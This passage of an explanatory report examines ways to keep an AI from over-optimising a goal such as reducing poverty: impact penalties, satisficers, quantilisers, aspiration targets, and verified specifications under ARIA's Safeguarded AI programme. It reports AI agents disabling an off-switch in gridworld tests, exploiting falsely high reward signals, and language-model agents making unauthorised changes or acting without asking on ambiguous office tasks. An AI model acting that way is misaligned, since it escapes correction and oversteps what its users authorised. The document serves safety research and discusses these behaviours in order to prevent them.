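The auxiliary goals do not have to include what people care about. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and as few as five were enough to prevent side effects in one test. An accident that makes one goal unreachable usually makes many others unreachable too. Spilt paint, for example, interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor.

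| Test | Behaviour to avoid | No penalty | Relative reachability | AUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options | Pushing a crate into a corner | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Damage | Bumping into a person | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Correction | Disabling the off-switch | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Offset | Putting a rescued vase back on the belt | Passed | Failed | Passed |
| Interference | Blocking a pallet on its way to a person | Passed | Passed | Passed |

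AUP passed the off-switch test because it penalises gains as well as losses. An agent that avoids shutdown becomes much better able to pursue almost any goal, so AUP counts this as a large change. Relative reachability counts only losses. This version of it failed the vase test because it compared the world with one where the agent had never acted.

The AUP agent that passed all five tests could plan with a perfect model of its gridworld. A simpler version that learned by trial and error failed the off-switch test. In the crate test, it caused damage when *λ* was small. When *λ* was above 1, it never finished any task that ended when it reached a goal square, because ending the episode was the largest change it could make, removing its ability to pursue every auxiliary goal.

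### Reading preferences from the present world

An intact vase in the middle of a busy room suggests that people have taken care to walk round it. Rohin Shah and colleagues (2019) use this kind of evidence to infer what people value, assuming that people have already arranged the world to suit themselves. An AI could learn to protect the vase this way without being told to.

Krakovna and colleagues expect this method to make an agent interfere with natural change, because it treats the starting state as the baseline. Turner and colleagues add that the method assumes the correct reward is linear in the features of the world, so that each extra unit of a feature is worth the same as the last, which is not true of income.

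The present world also contains a great deal of poverty, which poor people did not choose. An AI that treated every lasting feature of the world as a preference might conclude that people want slums. The method seems more useful for finding unlisted attributes. If a city has kept a park for a century on land where it could have built offices, its residents probably value the park.

### Penalties for language-model agents

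*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) applied an AUP-style penalty to language models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played a text adventure in which the most rewarding moves are sometimes unethical. Five copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each move, each looking for a different kind of wrongdoing. A move's penalty depended on how far its scores differed from those of the move with the fewest ethical violations.

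Their system raises *λ* after each violation and lowers it slightly after each clean move. With a target of one violation in 20 moves, 19 clean moves cancel the rise from one violation. The table gives averages over ten runs of 100 moves.

| Setting | Violation rate | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the move with the fewest violations | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
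| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The mildest penalty cut violations by about two-fifths without clearly reducing reward, while the strictest reduced reward by about a quarter. In a separate test on programming tasks, the AI also got less work done under safer settings.

The method controls how often things go wrong in the long run. Overman and Bayati say it is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes. It also needs a safe default action and feedback on what went wrong. A violation rate of 5 per cent may be fine in a game, but a single bad decision about a country's food supply could do damage that no later increase in *λ* would undo.

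Side effects are common even when the task is small. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The models met the user's goal in 89.2 per cent of runs, but also made at least one unauthorised change in 15.2 per cent. For example, a model asked to reply to a customer might also comment on an internal ticket. The rate of unauthorised changes ranged from 5.5 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9 per cent for Qwen 3.5 Plus.

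Much of the trouble came from ambiguous requests, on which the models acted without asking in 38.8 per cent of runs, despite instructions to ask in such cases. On the unambiguous tasks, only 4.1 per cent of successful runs included an unauthorised change. The experiment did not test an impact penalty, but it suggests that the goal sentence would be much harder, because that sentence is far more ambiguous than a request to forward an email. The researchers could also list exactly which changes each user had authorised, which nobody could do for the world economy.

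Other safeguards block or flag individual actions that are hard to reverse. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) discusses a widely used standard that lets software label its tools as read-only or destructive, though the labels are only advisory. When small models learned to ask for confirmation without seeing these labels, they tied the habit to particular tool names and lost much of it when given new tools.

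### When success is the side effect

Making the world richer and less unequal is an enormous change, so a strict penalty on change would stop the AI from achieving it. If the penalty is loose enough to allow the goal, it also allows the damage it was meant to prevent.

In the river and port example, suppose another plan also earns a reward of 1 but improves both the river and the port, so that the AI could score 20 on each auxiliary goal instead of 10. AUP penalises gains as well as losses, so the penalty term is 20/20, or 1, twice as large as for the plan that ruins the river. If *λ* is 1.5, the plan that improves both scores −0.5 and the plan that ruins the river scores 0.25. An AI choosing between these two plans and doing nothing would ruin the river.

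Counting only losses would fix this example but remove the protection for the off-switch. It also would not fully solve the problem, because large economic changes nearly always close off some options. A new railway uses up farmland, and a village whose young people find better jobs in the city may never recover.

Krakovna and colleagues compare a vase that an agent can walk round with eggs that it must break to make an omelette. If the penalty for side effects has the right weight, the agent won't break the vase to save a little time, but it will break the eggs to make the omelette. The same trade-off is alarming when the reward is for ending world poverty, because so large a reward could outweigh almost any damage.

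Designers might start with a very high *μ*, at which the AI does nothing, and reduce it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein do not consider this especially safe. The designers might lower *μ* a million times with no effect, and the next reduction might skip the useful range and let the AI do something dangerous. There may also be no useful range. If people notice that the AI has acted, the news could affect economic policy and the future of AI research, which would itself be a large impact.

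### Exempting the changes people want

Armstrong and Levinstein reply that people find it easier to describe the good they want than all the harm they fear, so designers can exempt the good from the penalty. In the simplest version, the AI may send one message of advice, and the penalty applies to everything else it does. This stops it from seizing a power station, but the message could still be dangerous.

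A more careful version exempts one intended result from the limit. Suppose people want stock-market advice, and will announce after a year that the advice was good if they have become ten times richer. The AI must then keep the world similar to one in which it was never switched on but people got lucky and made the same announcement. To make such luck possible, the designers could arrange for a random stock tip to go out whenever the AI stays off. With 1,000 stocks to choose from, the tip would pick the best stock one time in 1,000. The AI makes that lucky result more likely, and its other effects on the world should stay small.

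The announcement only determines which worlds without the AI are used for comparison. The AI is not rewarded for bringing the announcement about, so the announcement does not have to capture everything people want. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that telling the AI to make it happen would be very dangerous.

For world poverty, the exemption works only if the result could plausibly happen without the AI. Suppose poverty has a one in ten chance of halving over the next 20 years without the AI. The AI would then have to make the world resemble the ones in which poverty halved anyway, presumably for ordinary reasons such as good harvests and competent governments. But a tenfold rise in everyone's income within five years would almost never happen without the AI. The few worlds where it did might be very strange, perhaps because someone else had switched on a similar AI, so resembling them would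 offer little protection.

Armstrong and Levinstein also suggest dividing a task between AIs. To deflect an asteroid with a laser, one AI calculates the horizontal aim and the other the vertical aim, and each acts as if the other were switched off. Each therefore expects the laser to miss and regards its own impact as low, but their combined calculations deflect the asteroid. This works because people know in advance that they need exactly two numbers and what to do with them. Nobody knows how to divide the task of ending poverty in this way. The method also fails if the AIs can move around and discover each other.

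An impact penalty discourages nearly all change, so it doesn't require a list of attributes, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's rule of holding every unlisted attribute fixed does. But each time designers exempt a change from the penalty, they have to describe part of what they want.

### Stopping at good enough

Designers can also limit how hard the AI searches. A satisficer accepts any plan that scores above a set level and has no reason to look for a better one. This gives the goal "richer and less unequal" an end point, but the AI could still reach it by extreme means.

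Suppose a satisficer has to raise Sen's index for the five-person economy from 24 to at least 30. Moving 10 units from the richest person to the poorest raises it only to 27.2, while the death of the poorest person raises it to 31.9. If the satisficer considers these plans in that order, it rejects the transfer and accepts the death. It may also accept the plan that a maximiser would choose, since the highest-scoring plan always meets the target if any plan does.

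The outcome depends on which plans the satisficer considers and in what order. If it takes the first acceptable plan from a list of ordinary government policies, it will probably choose a familiar one. If it starts with the plan most certain to meet the threshold, it may choose something drastic, because a cautious policy can always fall short.

### Choosing at random from ordinary plans

By design, a quantiliser draws its plans from ordinary actions, such as those a competent official might take. It ranks these actions by score and picks one at random from the best-scoring fraction *q*. Jessica Taylor proposed the method at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces it with the example of an AI that tries to win money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash.

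If *p* is the probability that someone would ordinarily take a particular action, then

probability that the quantiliser takes it ≤ *p*/*q*.

When *q* is 1 per cent, the quantiliser discards 99 per cent of ordinary behaviour, so each remaining action becomes 100 times as likely. An action with an ordinary probability of one in a million therefore has a probability of at most one in ten thousand. A maximiser would take that action every time if it scored highest.

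The bound also covers harms that nobody has thought of. On average, the top 1 per cent of actions cause at most 100 times as much harm as ordinary actions. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of agents, compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten one. The apple is very likely to be safe, even though nobody has checked any of them.

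*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proves a related result for an agent whose reward signal is sometimes false. Suppose a million situations have rewards between 0 and 1, and the signal is falsely high in 100 of them. An agent that maximises the signal may settle in one of those 100. The paper's agent instead picks at random from the situations where the signal is at least 1 minus the square root of the fraction that are false, which is 0.99 here. If the true reward is that high in 10,000 situations, the agent ends up in a false one about 1 per cent of the time.

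These guarantees have conditions that are easy to break. If an AI chooses from the top 1 per cent at each of ten successive steps, the factor of 100 applies ten times, and the bound for the whole sequence becomes useless. The quantiliser should therefore choose among complete plans. Someone must also supply the pool of ordinary plans and decide how small *q* can safely be. According to *Embedded Agency*, lowering *q* can seem to improve performance while the risk grows, until the system fails, possibly without warning. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rough limit suggests that even choosing from the top 1 per cent may be too selective if the score is only a fairly good proxy.

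### Twenty-five decisions

In his work on deceptive siren worlds, Armstrong suggested another way to restrict the search. Suppose people choose 25 yes-or-no decisions that matter for the future, such as which charities to support. The possible combinations of answers give 2²⁵, or about 33.6 million, possible worlds. That may be enough to include an acceptable world but too few to include a deceptive one. Because people already consider these decisions important, the resulting worlds should be more promising than the same number picked at random.

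The argument depends on how rare deceptive worlds are. Suppose one world in a million is acceptable, so that the search finds about 34 acceptable worlds. If one world in a trillion is deceptive, the chance that the search includes any deceptive worlds is about one in 30,000. If one in 100 million is deceptive, that chance rises to more than one in four. A search that picks the most attractive world will choose a deceptive one whenever one is included.

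Picking at random from the worlds that pass inspection is much safer. In the less favourable case, only about 1 per cent of those worlds would be deceptive. Taking the first acceptable world gives the same odds if the AI searches in random order. Armstrong came to prefer this rule after a commenter suggested it.

Armstrong also requires that none of the decisions switch on an AI that itself searches for worlds people will approve of. If one did, the 33.6 million worlds would include the results of a much larger search.

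### Aiming for a range

Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, give an AI a set of acceptable results instead of a score to raise. The group includes Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. An instruction to buy ten pieces of fruit for at most €1 each becomes

oranges + apples = 10, and cost ≤ 10.

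The AI gains nothing by buying an eleventh apple. For the goal "make the world richer and less unequal", the set could require mean income to rise by 10 to 20 units and the Gini coefficient to fall by 0.05 to 0.10.

The method first estimates which results the AI could reach from each situation. At every step, it selects, sometimes at random, an action that keeps the target within reach, and then updates the target. If the aim is to raise mean income by 20 over two years and the first year's policy is certain to add 12, the target for the second year is 8. Many actions usually fit the target, so designers can add rules to pick the more cautious ones.

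Dima and colleagues prove that the expected result falls within the target set, provided the AI has a correct and finite model of its world and the target is achievable. But the expected result is an average, so the actual result can still miss the target. For example, a plan with equal chances of a mean income of 20 and one of 90 has an expected mean of 55, which meets a target of 50 to 60 even though neither possible result does.

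A target can sometimes rule out gambles. If the expected number of the original five people left alive must be five, the plan can't put any of them at risk of death, because the number can never rise above five to offset a possible death. But no real policy is that safe, so designers would have to decide how much risk to accept. They would also have to specify a range for every unlisted attribute they wanted to protect, or rely on the rules for cautious actions.

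### Do ordinary plans ever end poverty?

The quantiliser's bound limits the chance of choosing good plans as well as bad ones. Suppose one ordinary plan in 10,000 would greatly reduce world poverty. A quantiliser that picks from the top 1 per cent of plans has at most a 1 in 100 chance of choosing such a plan. To choose one reliably, it has to pick from only the top 0.01 per cent, and then a disastrous plan with an ordinary probability of one in a million could have up to a 1 in 100 chance of being chosen.

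Ordinary human actions have made the world much richer, but this took millions of people nearly two centuries, and no official planned the whole of it. A pool of actions one official might take this year includes better school meals and simpler benefit forms, while a pool of whole national programmes includes larger gains but also famines and wars that governments have caused.

Designers could use the smaller pool repeatedly and check the results each time. If each choice carries at most a one-in-10,000 chance of a particular disaster, 100 choices carry at most a one-in-100 chance. This seems a reasonable way to improve public services, provided people can recognise a bad result before the next choice. But progress would be slow, and a government with good advisers could make many of the same improvements.

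The pool of plans also changes as AI spreads. Once officials routinely hand hard problems to AI agents, "ask a more powerful AI to end poverty" becomes an ordinary plan, and it may well score in the top 1 per cent. As *Embedded Agency* points out, a quantiliser has no particular reason to build its own limits into the systems it creates. Designers could remove such plans from the pool, but they would first have to recognise them, including plans to hire a contractor who uses an unrestricted AI.

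## What would a machine-checkable specification of acceptable outcomes look like?

Engineers who build aircraft controllers and medical devices specify mathematically what the device must never do, then try to prove that it never does it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes holding powerful AI systems to the same standard.

### A model, a specification and a verifier

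A guaranteed safe system has three components besides the AI. The first is a world model, a mathematical description that takes a state of the world and an action and returns the states that could follow, with their probabilities. Where nobody knows the probabilities, it can return a set of possible distributions. In the tax experiments, for example, the best rate depended on how strongly incomes respond to tax. If economists know only that this elasticity lies between 0.25 and 1, the model can include every value in that range, and a tax plan has to be acceptable for all of them.

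The second is the safety specification, a function that takes a policy (a rule for choosing actions) and a world model and returns a number from 0 to 1, such as the probability that nobody starves in the next ten years.

The third, the verifier, calculates that number, or a range that contains it. Suppose the designers require a probability of at least 0.999. A plan with a range of 0.9991 to 0.9998 passes, but one with a range of 0.998 to 0.9999 fails because the true value may be below 0.999. The verifier checks only the plan, so nobody needs to understand how the AI produced it.

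Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. For world models, Level 0 means there is no model and the assumptions are hidden in the training data. Level 1 is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. At Level 2, a machine learns a range of causal models, and people test whether it gives enough weight to those that scientists already use. At Level 3, experts audit the causal models in full. Level 4 requires a proof that the model is faithful to the laws of physics. Level 5 needs no model, because the specification holds in every possible world. "This program never sets a tax rate above 60 per cent" could be a Level 5 claim, because it concerns only the program's output.

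Nobody can derive a model of a national economy from physics, so a specification for the goal sentence would have to rely on Level 2 or 3. A single system can mix levels, using a strict model of its own sensors and a looser model of the people around it.

The table gives the levels for specifications, with possible examples from economic policy.

| Level | Kind of specification | Possible example |
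|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | An AI sets taxes with no stated limits |
| 1 | People judge the system by intuition | A panel rates each budget |
| 2 | Ordinary language that an opaque AI interprets | "Make the world richer and less unequal", given to a chatbot |
| 3 | Hand-written rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise | "The lowest pension never falls" |
| 4 | Logical rules in which neural networks recognise some human concepts | "Nobody goes hungry", with a network that recognises hunger |
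| 5 | Rules that AI writes in parts and people audit in full | Thousands of such rules, each with a human reviewer |
| 6 | Hand-written rules for broad properties that are hard to formalise | A general ban on harming people |
| 7 | Everything that people might want, in every context | A complete human morality |

Yudkowsky's essay on wishes implies that only Level 7 is safe. Guaranteed safe AI depends on a lower level being enough, at least for preventing the worst outcomes.

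A Level 0 verifier provides no quantitative guarantee. Levels 1 to 5 are kinds of testing, from improvised trials to automated tools that probe the system's internal states. Level 6 and 7 methods would cover every possible input if they ran forever, and Level 7 methods start with the inputs that seem likely to cause trouble. Level 8 methods also calculate how much remains uncovered when the checking stops. A Level 9 verifier provides an upper bound, possibly zero, on the probability of failure, and at Level 10 the proof is also short enough for people to read. Dalrymple and colleagues consider Levels 8 to 10 necessary for a strong guarantee.

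They do not think testing alone is enough for dangerous systems. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without help from its test driver, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. But other drivers may become more aggressive once they get used to such cars, and the estimate would then no longer hold. A system that reorganised an economy would change its test conditions far more than the car does.

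### From the best world to an acceptable one

Unlike a system that maximises an objective, one that has to meet a specification needs only an acceptable plan. Dalrymple and colleagues require that a specification can be satisfied completely, so it cannot include an unbounded measure of how good the world is. Once a system has satisfied the specification, nothing in it pushes the system to go further. The goal "richer" would therefore need a threshold, such as "at least 20 per cent richer".

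Specifications can also express requirements that reward functions usually can't. They can constrain a whole course of events ("consumption never falls below this level") or refer to what would have happened otherwise ("nobody dies who would have lived without the AI"). They can also compare possible histories, for example by requiring that two benefit claimants who differ only in surname always get the same decision.

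### A sample specification

The following specification is an illustration for one country over ten years, and its numbers have no authority. In words:

- With a probability of at least 99.9 per cent, two floors hold in every one of the next ten years. At least 99 per cent of the population survives the year, and the poorest fifth consume on average at least 95 per cent of what the poorest fifth consume today.
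- With a probability of at least 80 per cent, there is some year in the next ten when mean income is at least 20 per cent higher than today and the Gini coefficient is at least 0.03 lower.

Probabilistic computation tree logic, one of the formal languages that Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, can express both lines:

P≥0.999 [ G≤10 ( *s* ≥ 0.99 ∧ *c* ≥ 0.95*c*₀ ) ] ∧ P≥0.8 [ F≤10 ( *y* ≥ 1.2*y*₀ ∧ *g* ≤ *g*₀ − 0.03 ) ]

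| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| P≥0.999 [ … ] | The probability of what is in the brackets is at least 0.999 |
| G≤10 | "Globally": true now and in every year up to the tenth |
| F≤10 | "Finally": true in at least one year up to the tenth |
| ∧ | And |
| *s* | Share of the population that survives the year |
| *c* | Average consumption of the poorest fifth, adjusted for prices |
| *y* | Mean income, adjusted for prices |
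| *g* | Gini coefficient |
| *c*₀, *y*₀, *g*₀ | Today's values |

The bound on the probability of a breach is 0.1 per cent over the whole ten years, or roughly one in 10,000 per year. In the five-person economy, the target would be a mean income of at least 48 and a Gini of at most 0.37. Killing the poorest person would meet the Gini target but violate the survival floor, because only 80 per cent of the population would be left.

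Suppose a verifier checks four plans and finds these invented values:

| Plan | Probability that the floors hold | Probability of reaching the target | Expected rise in mean income | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.9995 | 0.10 | 8% | Fails |
| Gradual reform | 0.9994 | 0.83 | 24% | Passes |
| Faster reform | 0.9991 | 0.81 | 45% | Passes |
| Crash programme | 0.9970 | 0.95 | 60% | Fails |

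A system that maximised expected income would choose the crash programme. The specification excludes that programme and gives no reason to prefer faster reform to gradual reform. If the designers told the system to choose the passing plan with the highest income, optimisation pressure would return, and the system could sacrifice anything the specification leaves out, such as free time and clean rivers, to raise income. The specification removes this pressure only if the system stops searching once it finds a plan that passes.

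The variables can refer to things that nobody observes directly. If *c* stands for the food and fuel that poor households use, editing the official figures does not raise it. The world model must then represent what households use separately from the records of it, or the verifier could not distinguish a real rise in *c* from a falsified survey.

The sample has faults that show how much depends on small choices. "Finally" is satisfied by a single good year, so a government could borrow heavily, reach the target in year six and lose it in year seven. The designers could replace the target with

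P≥0.8 [ F≤10 ( P≥0.9 [ G≤5 ( *y* ≥ 1.2*y*₀ ∧ *g* ≤ *g*₀ − 0.03 ) ] ) ],

which requires a point within ten years from which the gains have at least a 90 per cent chance of lasting five more.

The floor on survival is both too strict and too loose. If there is a 1 per cent chance that an epidemic will break it whatever the AI does, no plan can have a 99.9 per cent chance of meeting it, and the verifier will reject them all. In an ordinary year, perhaps 99.2 per cent of people survive, so in a country of 10 million a plan could cause up to 20,000 extra deaths without breaking the 99 per cent floor.

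### Harm compared with doing nothing

Both faults arise because the floor counts all deaths, whatever their cause. A definition of harm could count only those that the AI causes. Joseph Halpern, one of the 17 authors, has worked on formal definitions of this kind with Sander Beckers and Hana Chockler.

Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, gives an example of a specification that limits the probability of someone coming to harm under the AI in circumstances where they would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. In simplified form:

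P( harmed with the AI ∧ unharmed if the AI does nothing ) ≤ *δ*,

where *δ* (delta) is the highest acceptable risk.

Suppose 80,000 people in the country of 10 million would die next year if the AI did nothing, and 78,000 would die under its plan. Measured by the floor on survival, this is an improvement. But the plan might save 7,000 people and kill 5,000 others. A randomly chosen person's probability of counterfactual harm would then be 5,000 in 10 million, or one in 2,000. A *δ* of one in a million would exclude the plan. Deaths that would have happened anyway, such as those in an epidemic, do not count against the plan.

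However, nearly every large policy changes who dies. A new railway moves traffic off some roads and onto others, so some people die in accidents that would not otherwise have happened, even if total deaths fall by half. A very low *δ* would forbid the railway. Comparing the world with one where the AI does nothing also has some of the problems that Krakovna and colleagues found with their baselines.

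If losing income counts as harm, the definition is a particular problem for the goal sentence. Moving 10 units from the richest of the five people to the poorest leaves the richest worse off than if the AI had done nothing, so the plan would certainly harm someone. Designers who wanted to allow redistribution would have to define harm more narrowly, for example as injury or falling below a minimum income.

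Whoever writes the specification would also have to decide the unclear cases. Dalrymple and colleagues note that people dispute whether certain things count as harm. A measurable stand-in for harm would be subject to Goodhart's law. One way round this is to make the rule stricter than safety requires, though it would then exclude some harmless plans.

### Boundaries and a minimum standard of living

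David "davidad" Dalrymple has also considered building the floors from boundaries, an idea that draws on work by Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant. A boundary separates the inside of something from its surroundings and controls what passes through. A cell has a membrane, a person has skin, and a bank has walls, passwords and rules about who may sign. Poisoning someone or breaking into the bank's computers crosses a boundary without going through the channels that the person or bank controls, but making them an offer they are free to refuse does not.

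A rule against crossing boundaries needs no measure of welfare, and it may be easier to formalise than harm because it concerns which influences reach the inside of a system. But it is better at preventing violence than poverty. An AI could buy a country's entire grain harvest at the asking price without touching anyone's body or breaking into a bank, and the country could still starve. The rule could also forbid acceptable policies such as taxes, because a government collects them whether or not the household agrees.

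Dalrymple has therefore also suggested requiring a minimum of good things, such as everyone having access to enough resources to maintain at least their previous standard of living. This would prevent the famine. In the five-person economy, though, it would also protect the richest person's income of 100, so inequality could fall only if poorer people's incomes rose. If the poorest person's income rose from 10 to 20 and nobody else's changed, the Gini would fall from 0.40 to 0.34. A government that wanted to move money from rich to poor would need to set a lower minimum for the rich.

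### A few features that might be enough

Dalrymple's Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis is that a set of features people can understand is enough to make existential safety very likely. Existential safety means that humanity neither dies out nor permanently loses control of its future. Dalrymple doesn't expect anyone to formalise everything that people value.

Each feature scores a course of events over a limited time, and the highest possible score is 0. The floor on consumption could become the lowest value over the ten years of

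min(0, *c* − 0.95*c*₀).

This feature is 0 if consumption stays at or above the floor and negative if it ever falls below. Doubling the consumption of the poor therefore scores no better than keeping it at the floor. The hypothesis is that people can be reasonably confident humanity is safe if all the features stay near 0, and that scientifically achievable technology can keep them there.

Dalrymple finds this plausible because "Don't kill everyone" is a much weaker requirement than "Follow every principle that humanity would endorse if it knew more and thought more clearly." He needs only a property somewhere in between, strong enough to guarantee the first and much easier to write than the second. This gives some reason to hope that such a property can be found, but it does not identify one.

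The definitions of harm, the boundaries and this hypothesis all concern preventing catastrophe. A world could keep every feature at 0 and still have a billion people in poverty and a Gini of 0.7. In the sample specification, these ideas apply to the first half of the formula, which sets floors. The second half states the improvement as a target for growth and inequality. The same logic can express both halves, and a verifier could check them in the same way. But people have to choose the numbers in the target, because no theory of harm or boundaries implies that income should rise by 20 per cent or that the Gini should fall by 0.03.

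### The gatekeeper

Dalrymple first presented these ideas in a plan called the Open Agency Architecture, which divides into stages the work that a single powerful agent might otherwise do. One stage gathers scientific knowledge into a world model that people understand. Another, which needs more ingenuity, searches for plans. Computers check each plan against formal specifications before anyone carries it out. For a fixed period after deployment, while the AI builds large-scale infrastructure, the features would score only the difference that the AI's own actions make.

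Dalrymple intended the system as a stopgap to protect humanity from dangerous AIs while philosophers and scientists worked on the deeper question of what an AI should value. He has since called his draft largely outdated and replaced it with a research programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious research.

In that programme, Dalrymple planned a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI act only within agreed limits. One version of an ordinary advanced AI model would help experts write the world model and specification, another would search for proofs, and a third would train the controller that does the work, such as balancing an electricity grid. The controller would have to perform well in normal conditions and be simple enough to verify.

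People would not have to trust the AI that searches for proofs, because it would produce a certificate that a small, simple program can check. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a while, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes seconds. Many proofs are also easier to check than to find. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a few hundred lines of code written by people can check a formal proof, however long the search for it took.

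The guarantee would apply for a limited time, during which monitors would compare incoming data with the world model. If the two no longer matched, a more cautious backup controller would take over. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the system should switch to a safe mode at the end of the period unless it passes verification again. Short periods also make the proof easier, because the model has to cover less of the future.

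Dalrymple chose much smaller problems than world poverty for the first tests, including power grids, supply chains, clinical trials and mobile phone networks. Each problem had to be one that scientists already broadly understand, that is predictable in principle, and that is hard mostly because it has many interacting parts. National income distribution does not obviously meet these conditions, because economists disagree about causes as well as details, and people change their behaviour when they learn what a model predicts.

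### Whose floors and whose targets?

A verifier would certify that a system meets its specification even if the specification were cruel. Dalrymple recognised that a general method for making AI systems follow arbitrary specifications carries this danger, and part of the programme pays social scientists to work on who should write the specifications. They are to develop ways for different groups to deliberate about acceptable risks and decide whether a system should be used, and to suggest "quantitative bargaining solutions" for combining people's aims.

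A bargaining solution is a rule for choosing among options when the parties want different things. The programme does not commit to one rule. The best-known rule, by the mathematician John Nash, measures each party's gain relative to what it would get without an agreement, and picks the option with the highest product of gains. Suppose one group mostly wants growth and another mostly wants equality, and they are choosing the target for the sample specification.

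| Target | Benefit to growth group | Benefit to equality group | Product of gains if both get 0 without agreement | Product if the growth group gets 4 without agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly growth | 9 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Balanced | 5 | 4 | 20 | 4 |
| Mostly equality | 1 | 7 | 7 | Growth group refuses |

Adding up the benefits would favour the mostly-growth target, with a total of 10. Nash's rule picks the balanced target if neither group gets anything without an agreement, but the mostly-growth target if the growth group would do fairly well anyway. The rule therefore favours people who would be well off without an agreement, which is a problem when the goal is to reduce inequality. Designers could use a different baseline, such as an equal share for everyone, but choosing it would already settle much of the dispute.

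Arrow's proof, which Korinek and Balwit cite against general voting methods, does not rule out Nash's rule. Nash's rule does not meet Arrow's condition that the ranking of two options must not depend on a third, because it compares every option with what would happen if no agreement were reached.

Writing the specification down does make the dispute visible. Dalrymple and colleagues expect this to help democratic oversight, because regulators and the public can read and challenge the assumptions. A citizen could object that 95 per cent of today's consumption is too low for the poorest fifth, which would be impossible if the number were hidden in a neural network.

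### What ARIA has changed

The programme, called Safeguarded AI, has a budget of £59 million and runs until the end of 2027. It has dropped much of the gatekeeper plan since 2025. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a call for proposals dated 2 April, sought an organisation to do the machine learning. ARIA had set aside £18 million for a non-profit body. It planned for up to five teams to spend three and a half months on full proposals, and for the winner to work from the beginning of 2026 until the programme ended.

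The programme stopped the selection shortly before applications closed and never chose a specialist team. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple said that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He thought general-purpose models would soon have many of the skills the team was meant to develop, and that the programme would more likely than not have rejected every applicant.

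The agency also cancelled a second round of trials in physical systems such as power grids, and turned to cybersecurity. The trials were meant to demonstrate a safer way of giving people access to powerful AI. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, an overview of the programme from mid-2026, rapid progress had disproved the assumption that developers might not make dangerous AI openly available. Existing projects were to finish as planned. One team had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over as director.

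In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann moves the £18 million to open-source tools that AI agents can use to write and check formal models, specifications and proofs. The hope in the first thesis was to persuade governments and companies to use the most advanced AI only behind gatekeepers. Dalrymple thought this would require the whole route to take less than 15 years and yield more than 5 per cent of what unrestricted AI would be worth along the way. Ammann now considers timely international agreement less likely, and aims instead to make society more resilient to AI.

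The first products will probably be secure software. Dalrymple's leading candidate was a firewall (a program that filters network traffic) with a proof that it works as specified. In an earlier American military programme, software with formal proofs had already withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. More recently, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* has invited teams to build security software in eight-week cycles, with a separate team attacking each result. ARIA has not announced that any gatekeeper is in use.

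Ammann keeps some of the original plan. She still describes specifications as claims in probabilistic temporal logic, including limits on harm relative to what would happen if the AI did nothing. She also keeps the work on bargaining, and wants specifications to come close to what the affected public would endorse on reflection.

The revised thesis mentions the economy only as a possible use. Ammann lists macroeconomic modelling, along with climate, weather and epidemics, as a field where formal methods could make scientific models easier to audit and combine. The models would help people make decisions, and would not be used to certify an AI to act on its own. She suggests that computers might have to check whether the parts of such models are consistent with one another instead of whether they are correct. An economic model could pass that check and still be wrong about how a tax affects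 the poorest fifth.

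## Can such a specification be written, and what would a proof about it show?

Suppose a verifier certifies that, under some economic plan, the poorest fifth will almost certainly keep at least 95 per cent of their present consumption. The certificate could still mislead people if the formula does not mean what its writers intended, or if the world model is wrong about the economy. Finding a proof at all is also difficult in practice. AI systems have improved quickly at finding proofs and at turning ordinary language into formulas, but there is little sign of similar progress in modelling a whole society.

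### A true proof of the wrong statement

Suppose a government wants a rule that nobody may cut a poor household's benefits. For every household, the formula should be

poor → benefits not cut,

where the arrow means "if … then". A careless writer might instead put

poor ∧ benefits not cut,

where ∧ means "and". The formula applies to every household, so every household now has to be poor. A plan that impoverished everyone and left benefits alone would satisfy it, and the verifier would issue a flawless proof.

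*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) found this slip in the human-written specifications for 15 of 161 programming problems. Proof software does not catch it. For example, the core of Lean, a widely used proof checker, does not check whether a formal statement matches the problem it came from (*SemantEq*, 2026).

The main risk of this approach is a valid proof of a statement that is too weak, because when the proof succeeds, nobody has a reason to look for the fault. A statement that is too strict is easier to catch, since the search for a proof usually fails and someone looks for the reason.

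### Specifications for small programs

*CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI systems could turn descriptions of 161 small programs into formal specifications. To show that its specification was faithful, a system had to write it without seeing a reference specification written by a person, then prove in Lean that the two were equivalent. It also had to write a program and prove that the program met the reference.

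*VERINA* (2025), a similar benchmark, criticised this test for assuming that the reference was correct and complete. Its own scoring also compares each specification with a reference, but more loosely. An AI prover tries to determine whether the two agree. It usually can't, and the scoring then relies on software tests.

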